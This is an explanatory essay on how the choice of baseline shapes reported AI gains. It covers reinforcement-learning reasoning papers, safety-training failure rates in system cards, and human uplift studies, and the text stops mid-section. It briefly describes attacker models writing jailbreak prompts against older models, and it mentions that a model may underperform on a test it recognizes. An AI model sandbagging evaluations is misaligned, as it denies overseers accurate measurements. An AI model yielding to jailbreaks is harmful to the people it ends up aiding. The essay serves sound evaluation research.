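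A limit on answer length can also hide what a base model can do. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from how often a model finished within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better under the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the base models scored 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Yang chose these problems using half of the answers and scored the models on the other half, which guards against regression to the mean.

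Finishing sooner saves money, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better. Yang also found some evidence of better reasoning. In sixteen of the twenty pairs, the base model nearly always had enough room to finish, and in all sixteen the trained model's finished physics answers were right more often. This higher accuracy added about 3 points to the score on average.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, can also affect scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied it from 0 to 1 for nine models and found that scores changed by up to 15 points. Prompts can have an even larger effect. The Spurious Rewards team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that, without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt of meaningless filler text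 than with its default prompt on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Evaluators can choose the wrong setting without noticing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which a default setting switched off the model's written reasoning, and four GPUs ran for four hours in the wrong mode without an error message. The researchers noticed only because they had re-tested the baseline that day and got 1.1% for a rate they had previously measured at 24%. An error that lowers the baseline is probably easier to miss than one that lowers the final score, because it produces the large gain researchers hope for.

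### Seven papers with low base scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some reported large gains from surprising methods, such as rewarding answers at random or rewarding a model for its confidence. Most of the seven reported a score for the base model that was well below its score in the developer's own tests or in standardized ones. In several, the trained model's reported score was also lower than the base model's score in those better tests.

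One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500. Rewards for right answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The base score was 49.4%, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. With that baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks to 14.2 points and the gain from random rewards to 6.5. Rewarding the model merely for putting something in a box raised its score by 13.8 points, to about 63%, slightly below the score Hochlehnert and colleagues measured before any of this training.

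Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay, identifies two papers whose trained models did no better than the corrected baseline. The base model in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* scored higher than the trained one once the base model used the standard boxed format. The base model in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* matched or beat the trained one when its prompt included a few worked examples. The criticism of three other papers was that the evaluators had set the temperature too low.

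The essay has a weakness too, because it compares a base model's score on one test setup with a trained model's score on another. A commenter online pointed out that a better setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gains unchanged. The authors agreed that testing all the models the same way would be better, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained weights. (The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post does link to its models.) They also noted that other papers had measured the base model at about 64%, which supports the higher baseline but doesn't answer the objection.

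Results for another trained model, Oat-Zero, help to answer this question. Oat-Zero is a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it alongside its base model, as did Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The table shows the MATH-500 scores from both studies, in percent, next to the base scores from two of the seven papers.

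| Model | Criticized paper | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base model | 49.4 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| 7B Oat-Zero | – | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Gain, 7B | – | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B base model | 36.0 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| 1.5B Oat-Zero | – | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Gain, 1.5B | – | 21.8 | 7.5 |

Both trained models scored nearly the same in the two setups, but the smaller base model's score differed by 15 points. A change of setup can therefore affect a base model much more than a trained one, contrary to the commenter's suggestion. This evidence is indirect because Oat-Zero isn't from any of the seven papers. The table also shows that two careful teams can disagree about a baseline so much that one would credit the smaller model's training with about three times as much improvement as the other.

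The gains in the table suggest that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning, and the essay doesn't show otherwise. But we can't tell from the seven papers' published scores how much their methods taught the models. If a different prompt or temperature would have produced the same gain, the training may only have brought out what the base model could already do.

### When the surprising gains recur

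In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the surprising methods, such as training on a single example, with inaccurate rewards, or only on wrong answers, across different models and kinds of task. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, to measure how well each base model already did. Many of the surprising results appeared only when pass@k was high. Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on tasks the base model did poorly on.

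This pattern fits the idea that the surprising methods mostly bring out abilities the model already has. *Spurious Rewards* offers a possible mechanism. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code, even though they can't run it, and training with spurious rewards increased the share of answers that do this from 65% to over 90%. The paper attributes the increase to a bias in GRPO that can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information.

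Some of the base model's existing ability may be memorization. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem's text. It still correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems, but none from a newer competition, AIME 2025. This suggests that many of the MATH-500 problems were in its training data.

### Testing both models fairly

Tu and colleagues warn that some papers give the trained model more attempts at each problem than the base model. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the trained model got eight attempts and the base model got one, the comparison would show a gain of 64 points even if training had changed nothing. Tu and colleagues ask researchers to give both models the same number of attempts and to show how the scores change as that number grows.

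*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its trained version on MATH-500 in this way, using 24 sampling methods. At the three smallest numbers of attempts, the base model didn't match the trained one with any of the methods. It matched it with two methods at the next smallest number and with 13 at the largest. The trained model had a real advantage for a user who wants an answer in a few attempts, but that advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

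Tu and colleagues also re-tested published models by averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-weight model, had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but averaged 30.9% in the re-test, while the model it started from averaged 31.2%. The main problem was an inflated final score, not a low baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant gain for Open-RS3 (29.7% against 28.7%). AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra right answer adds 3.3 points. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, kept a lead of 7 to 8 points over that model in both re-tests.

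Testing the base and trained models with identical settings can still be unfair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Giving both models the prompt that suits the trained model can therefore lower the baseline.

Equal elicitation means making the same effort to get the best out of each model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, using a suitable prompt format, allowing enough tokens for long answers, and accepting correct answers in any format. On small benchmarks, they recommend at least ten runs. Tu and colleagues instead recommend shared sampling settings. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by fixing the number of attempts and the token limit but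 tuning the temperature and prompt for each model. The tuning should use separate problems, because the best score among many settings on a 30-problem test is partly luck.

Lyu describes a more drastic remedy by Wang and Heckel (2026), who briefly trained every model, including the base model, on the benchmark's kind of task before comparing them. The gap between base and trained models then largely disappeared. Because this changes the base model's weights, the comparison measures how much the longer training adds beyond a short adaptation to the test, and no longer shows what the original model could do.

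### One final score, two gains

The measured gain from CoCoS, the self-correction method that gives partial weight to the first answer, depends heavily on the baseline. CoCoS brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 54.2% on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Before the reinforcement learning, Cho and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on other code so that it would write programs the tests could run. That version scored 10.2% without worked examples in its prompt, so CoCoS improved on it by 44.0 points. The gain is 9.6 points when measured against the original model, which scored 44.6% with three examples in its prompt.

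The gain also depended on the baseline for the other two models. It was 48.4 or 31.8 points for Llama-3.2-1B, and 40.2 or 14.4 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

One argument for the lower baseline is that CoCoS also worked without examples. But anyone who wanted better programs from the original model could easily have added three examples. Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model on sample solutions and corrections, without reinforcement learning, and it reached 44.4%, almost the same as the original model with examples. Simpler methods could therefore have produced most of the 44-point gain. This doesn't undermine the paper's comparisons between training methods, because every method started from the same 10.2% version.

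Weak baselines are also common in other uses of machine learning. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow, faster than standard numerical methods do. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reports that 60 of the 76 understated how well the standard methods performed.

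## Safety training measured before and after

Companies that train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to answer people in distress more carefully, often report the result as a percentage cut in bad answers. The baseline is the earlier model's failure rate, which depends on which earlier model the company picks and which prompts it uses to test both models.

### Which model counts as "before"

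The base model is one possible baseline for safety training, but an awkward one, because it hasn't learned to act as an assistant and may respond to a dangerous request with rambling text that a grader counts as harmless.

Another baseline is a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses such versions to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse. For example, when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model kept refusing, so Anthropic could measure its capability only by testing the helpful-only version. A helpful-only model will answer most harmful requests, so almost any safety training looks close to perfect when compared with it.

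A company can also compare a model with the same model without its safeguards, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation) and separate programs that screen what users ask. Anthropic offers one model both as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. The last possible baseline is the previous product, which people would be using if the company hadn't released a new one.

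Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing and safety report published with the model, has enough figures to compare several of these choices. Anthropic sent each model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often the response was harmless. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, where the model has a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 0.47% of the requests.

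| "Before" model | Harmful answers before | Change to Fable 5.1 on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.33% | −91% |
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 3.06% | −85% |
| Opus 5 on claude.ai | 1.46% | −68% |
| Sonnet 5 on claude.ai | 0.80% | −41% |
| Fable 5 on claude.ai | 0.46% | +2% |

Anthropic publishes the rates but doesn't present them as reductions. The difference between 0.46% and 0.47% is well within the margin of error, so users moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 got about the same protection on this test. These figures leave out the screening programs that also run in production.

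With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gives harmful answers more often than Fable 5 (5.33% against 3.06%). The system prompt therefore accounts for most of Fable 5.1's low rate on claude.ai, though a reader who saw only the 91% figure could easily credit it to training. Anthropic reports the worse result and explains that its grading is deliberately strict. Many of the flagged responses, for example, discouraged drug use but still gave practical details.

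Even "the previous product" can mean several versions of a model, because companies update their models between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes a test in which a simulated user holds long conversations about self-harm. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9% of its messages. That is 39% lower than the 16.1% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, but three times the 3.3% for that model's June update. OpenAI compared the new model with the June update and reported a significant regression.

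### Keeping only the prompts that failed

The choice of prompts can produce a large reduction in the measured failure rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a developer runs a model once on 10,000 prompts. The model has a 50% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 1,000 prompts and a 5% chance for each of the other 9,000, so the developer should see about 500 failures in the first group and 450 in the second. The developer keeps those 950 prompts as a safety test and records a baseline failure rate of 100%, since the model failed every one of them.

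The developer reruns the same model without further training. It fails half of the 500 hard prompts and 5% of the 450 easy ones, for a total of 272.5 failures out of 950, or about 29%. The failure rate seems to have fallen by 71%, but on the full 10,000 prompts the model still fails 9.5% of the time, as before.

This is the same regression to the mean that occurs with pupils. The model usually handles nearly half of the selected prompts well and happened to fail them once. Stricter selection shrinks the effect but does not remove it. If the developer keeps only prompts that the model failed twice in a row, about 272 remain, and the unchanged model fails 46% of those on a third run, an apparent reduction of 54%.

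Running the old model again on the 950 prompts gives an accurate failure rate of 29%. But comparing a new model with it on these prompts is still unfair, because the developer selected them based on the old model's weaknesses. Suppose the new model is exactly as good overall, but the 1,000 prompts it fails half the time are all different from the old model's. Few of those prompts are in the test, so the new model fails only about 70 of the 950, or 7%. The failure rate seems to fall from 29% to 7%, a reduction of 74%, although each model fails 9.5% of all prompts.

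Rerunning the old model removes the effect of bad luck, but not the bias toward that model's particular weaknesses. Removing that bias requires prompts chosen without looking at the old model's failures.

### OpenAI's October 2025 comparison

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, talked about suicide, or had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% compared with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15. These figures are estimates from real ChatGPT traffic, not from a set of hard prompts.

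The same page also has results from a hard, automatically graded test and a review by clinicians. The hard-test column below converts OpenAI's scores into reductions in failures.

| Topic | Real traffic, against August GPT-5 | Hard test, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −65% | −89% | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −61% | −52% |
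| Emotional reliance | about −80% | −94% | −42% |

For psychosis and mania, a reader could quote a reduction of 39%, 65% or 89% for the same new model. The clinicians found the smallest reductions, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. The prompts and judges also differed, so this doesn't mean GPT-4o was safer than the August GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

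OpenAI states that it picked the hard test's examples because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI ran the August model on these tests retrospectively, and it gave acceptable responses to 27% of the mental health prompts, so the baseline wasn't simply a record of failures. That removes much of the bad-luck problem, but the prompts could still favor a new model over the ones whose failures guided the selection.

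The addendum also has scores for eleven older categories, such as harassment and extremism. The change in failures there ranged from a 12% rise to a 58% fall, with a median fall of just over a quarter, while failures on the two new tests fell by 90% and 95%. OpenAI had aimed the update at those two topics, so much of the difference is probably real, and the large drop in failures in real traffic supports this. Selection may well have added to the difference, but these figures can't show how much.

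The 65% to 80% figures have a different limitation because OpenAI doesn't give the failure rates behind them. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but doesn't say how often the model responded badly to those messages. A fall of 65% could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI credits the reduction for self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

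A month later, how much the next release had improved depended on whether it was compared with the August or the October model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August model on all of the hard tests but slightly worse than the October model on four of them, including mental health and emotional reliance. In early measurements on real users, it seemed slightly better than the October model on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI explains that its hard tests are closer to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models.

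### Why laboratories use hard prompts

Serious failures are rare, so a random sample of ordinary conversations may contain too few to compare two models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that in real traffic, GPT-5.1 produced disallowed hateful content in 38 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.2 in about 18. A random sample of 10,000 replies from each model would therefore contain about four failures from GPT-5.1 and two from GPT-5.2, too few to tell the models apart. On OpenAI's hard prompts, the failure rates were 15.9% and 2.1%, so 1,000 prompts would produce about 159 failures from GPT-5.1 and 21 from GPT-5.2.

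Even a huge sample is too small for rarer harms. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed extremist content about 0.8 times per 100,000 replies, or roughly six times in 700,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Hard prompts also help engineers find what still goes wrong, which a test that every model passes can't do.

The reduction on hard prompts need not match the reduction in real use. Williams and colleagues published both for three successive changes of model, so readers can compare them. These are the results for the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

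| Category | Hard prompts failed (%) | Change | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7 → 0.9 | −90% | 9.4 → 7.2 | −23% |
| Hate | 15.9 → 2.1 | −87% | 38.0 → 17.8 | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3 → 7.7 | −53% | 23.6 → 13.2 | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1 → 2.1 | −49% | 19.7 → 24.9 | +26% |
| Sexual content | 6.6 → 3.9 | −41% | 53.0 → 88.7 | +67% |
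| Violence | 14.5 → 9.1 | −37% | 11.3 → 11.4 | +1% |
| Harassment | 29.4 → 19.0 | −35% | 70.4 → 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2 → 4.7 | −35% | 5.5 → 5.0 | −9% |

In all eight categories, the hard prompts showed a bigger improvement than real traffic did, and in three of them the real failure rate went up. Both models passed every hard prompt on extremism. Selection is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that what people ask ChatGPT changes from week to week, and a single model's failure rate often moved more during its own deployment than between models. Hard prompts also do not always exaggerate changes. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate for hateful content more than tripled in real traffic but rose by only about a third on the hard prompts.

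Across all three model changes, a real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven. Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any of the hard prompts.

### More recent laboratory reports

Tests built from past failures don't always inflate the measured reduction in errors. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of prompts. One set came from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors, another represented ordinary fact-heavy conversations, and the third covered difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. If selection had badly distorted the flagged set, its reduction should have been larger than the ordinary set's. The reductions may have been similar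 because users had flagged answers from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant, so the prompts wouldn't have targeted that model's own weaknesses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also includes a test on user-flagged conversations, in which the new model's responses contained a factual error only 3% less often than its predecessor's.

The problem is clearer for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. For one fixed test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its past models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower on this test, which "is expected" because the prompts targeted earlier models. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%, so failures fell by 79%. If OpenAI made those prompts in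 the same way, part of that drop comes from aiming the attacks at the older models.

Half the prompts in the fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. These prompts test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond familiar attacks. The baseline could still be unfair, because even if the attacker was new to Astra, its attacks could have been refined against Sol.

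OpenAI's other jailbreak test is closer to a fair comparison. The attackers converse with each model and adapt to its replies, so they can look for Astra's weaknesses as well as Sol's. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

### What a reduction needs beside it

Absolute rates show how much a percentage reduction matters. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the hard prompts on harassment, and estimates that about 0.056% of its replies in ordinary use would potentially break the harassment policy, before counting other safeguards. Halving either rate is a 50% reduction, but it would prevent about nine failures per hundred hard prompts and about three potential violations per ten thousand ordinary replies.

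Fresh prompts are chosen without looking at either model's answers. To get them, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases with large changes, compared with seven for the hard prompts.

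Fresh prompts can still be difficult. An evaluator could sample every conversation about self-harm and one in a hundred of the rest, then count each of those a hundred times when calculating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest such skewed sampling for rare harms. The sampling is fair to both models as long as the evaluator chooses conversations by topic, before either model has answered. A developer that wants to use past failures could collect them from both models in the same way. In the earlier example with two equally good models, adding the new model's 950 failures to the old model's would make both fail the same share of the combined set.

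The evaluator should also rerun the old model several times, on the same prompts and in the same test setup as the new one. For example, without a rerun, harassment appeared to fall by 35%, from 56.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 in real traffic to 36.5 for GPT-5.4 in simulation. But when Williams and colleagues put GPT-5.2 through the simulation as well, its rate was 37.6, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the setup. After release, GPT-5.4's rate in real traffic was 63.4, higher than GPT-5.2's. A model may also underperform on a measurement it recognizes, and a rerun in the same setup wouldn't necessarily correct for that.

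A model that refuses everything would cut harmful answers by 100%, so a reported reduction should be accompanied by the rate of needless refusals. Anthropic measures needless refusals with requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are fine to answer. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai, where it has one. Per thousand requests of each kind, the system prompt prevented about 49 harmful answers and caused about three needless refusals. If harmless requests of this kind are more than about 14 times as common as harmful ones, the needless refusals outnumber the harmful answers prevented, though a harmful answer may do far more damage than a refusal.

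Counting needless refusals can also show progress that counting harmful answers doesn't. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about equally often on claude.ai, but needless refusals fell from 0.59% with Fable 5 to 0.34% with Fable 5.1.

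## Uplift studies and their control groups

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than a control group does without it. The control group's performance is the baseline, and its members can get bored, leave early or break the rules.

In a typical uplift study, researchers choose a task and the kind of person who will attempt it, such as laboratory biology and beginners. They decide what the control group may use, often the internet without AI. They recruit volunteers, record their prior experience and give everyone the same basic training. They then randomly assign each person to the AI group or the control group, and both groups work on the same task for the same amount of time. The person scoring the results doesn't know who had AI. The researchers report the gap between the groups as a difference or a ratio. If 40% of the AI group succeeds and 20% of the control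 group does, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or 2×.

### How a control group becomes too weak or too strong

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start of a study, but they can diverge later. A control group is too weak if it gets less time, less training or poorer tools than people without AI would normally have, or if its members try less hard because they know the other group has AI.

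Dropouts can bias the baseline in either direction, depending on how the researchers count them. Suppose 20 of 100 control participants would succeed if everyone stayed, but 30 drop out, including 5 who would have succeeded. If the researchers count the dropouts as failures, the control group's success rate is 15%. If they exclude the dropouts, it is 15 out of 70, or 21%.

Other things strengthen a control group without anyone noticing. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so people who are only supposed to search the web may be using AI all day. Control participants can also open a chatbot on their phones or pick up tips from friends in the AI group. If a share *q* of the control group uses AI, and gets as much from it as the AI group does, then

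measured uplift = (1 − q) × true uplift.

With a true uplift of 20 points and half the control group using AI, the study would find an uplift of 10 points.

Whether a researcher would prefer a weak or a strong control group depends on the study's purpose. A company selling an AI tool for office work gains from a weak control group, so it could compare workers using the tool with workers who have only a word processor. The same company may also want to show that its model doesn't help people make weapons. It would then gain from a strong control group, and could compare would-be attackers using the model with people who have an AI-assisted search engine. A developer that wants a reassuring result can also run a study too small to detect a real difference.

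### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used in research) stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 people to an AI group with access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control group with only the internet.

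The study's safeguards against AI use in the control group were unusually strict. Firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants used laptops supplied by the study, the two groups worked in separate spaces, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, which is about 1% of the control group's sessions. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Some participants may not have reported their AI use, but unreported use would have to be far more common to hide a large effect.

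There is also little sign that the control group was too weak. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before the assignment. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions, and the two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout. However, neither group could ask another person for help, which probably hurt the control group more because the AI group could ask a model.

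Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

So few participants succeeded that different outcomes for a handful of people in the control group could have changed the main result. If three of the five control participants who succeeded had failed, AI would have seemed to nearly double the success rate (a ratio of 1.97). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

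AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended regularly. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

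The cell-growing result also shows why an uplift study needs a control group. The researchers expected beginners to struggle with this task because people usually learn it from a mentor. An evaluator who assumed that novices couldn't do it alone might have credited AI with the whole 68.8%, although the measured difference between the groups was 13.5 points.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

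### A fourfold gain on written and coding tasks

A study published the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, with or without AI. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

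The 4.16 probably isn't a plain ratio of success rates, because the paper also describes a roughly fourfold rise on one benchmark as its most extreme result. It may be a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If so, and the control group got 20% right, the AI group would have got 51% right, which is still a large effect at about 2.5 times as many.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
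|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hands-on laboratory work | Multiple-choice, written and coding tasks |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Assignment | By chance | 10 people alternated between conditions; 47 had one condition each |
| AI answers in search | Firewalls blocked them | Participants used a search view without them |
| Check for other AI use | Firewalls and an exit survey | Logs of the study's own AI platform |
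| Pay | Hourly, with a bonus for completing the study | Hourly for most people on written tasks, with no reward for accuracy |

Both control groups could use the internet but not AI, so the choice of baseline probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the studies. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. A model can answer a written question by itself, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory study, participants who got good advice still had to carry it out by hand.

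Low motivation could also have widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues point out that most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. But this also gave them little financial reason to spend hours on a hard question. A bored participant with AI can still paste in the question and get a good answer, so low motivation probably lowers the control group's score more than the AI group's.

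Another part of the design made the control group stronger. On one virology task, the researchers gave all the novices the published paper the task was based on, but didn't give it to the models. They think this made the measured uplift smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI outperformed these experts on three of four benchmarks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. If the novices had longer, the experts were a weak comparison group, at least in terms of time.

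### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers (16, according to Fortune). The developers listed tasks they already intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Each developer worked under both conditions, and the tasks done without AI served as the baseline. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

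METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, largely because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

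Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours with AI. Without AI, five would still take 2 hours and the other five would take 20 hours each. If she submits all ten, the average is 2 hours with AI and 11 hours without, so AI reduces the average time by 82%. If she submits only the first five, the measured saving is zero, because withholding the slower tasks lowers the no-AI average to 2 hours.

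Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were mostly the slow ones, the average time without AI would again be too low. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time AI saves. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

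A bias in the other direction is also possible. People who have come to rely on AI may work more slowly without it than they did before, which would make the no-AI baseline weaker than one set by programmers who had never used AI. METR's figures can't separate this effect from the others.

### Comparing developers with their own past

Researchers can get a baseline from a company's records without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set developers a target of using AI to double their output of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, including many from before the developers used AI.

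In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company announced its target after the first period ended, so developers had no reason to hold back their output during it to make the later rise look larger.

Much of that rise may have happened without AI, for instance because the company was under pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore also compared each developer's change with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison.

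| Compared with | What the ratio measures | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The average developer in early 2025 | Output in April 2026 | 2.09× |
| The same developer's earlier months | Gain at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.81× |
| Earlier months, and colleagues in the same month | Gain at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.46× |
| Earlier months, and colleagues in the same month | Average gain since starting to use AI | 1.22× |
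| Earlier months, and only colleagues not yet using AI | Average gain since starting to use AI | 1.14× or 1.18× |

The two lowest figures come from statistical methods designed for people who adopt something at different times, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They take 1.46× as their main estimate, but warn that its exact size is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. Comparing each developer with her own past removes that fixed difference, but not the effect of a burst of enthusiasm that begins in the same month as the AI use.

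The colleagues who didn't use AI are also an imperfect baseline. The company introduced automated code review for everyone at about the same time, and some of them may have used AI tools that the records missed. Either could have raised their output and hidden part of AI's effect. Only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last model release in the study.

Developers could also have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request in the records grew from 35 changed lines to 61. He and colleagues estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. They didn't measure how useful the additional code was.

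METR can choose at random which tasks get AI, but the people and tasks that AI helps most may be missing from its study. He and colleagues can include enthusiastic AI users, but they can't be sure what those users would have produced in 2026 without AI.

### Baselines with a date, and baselines that move

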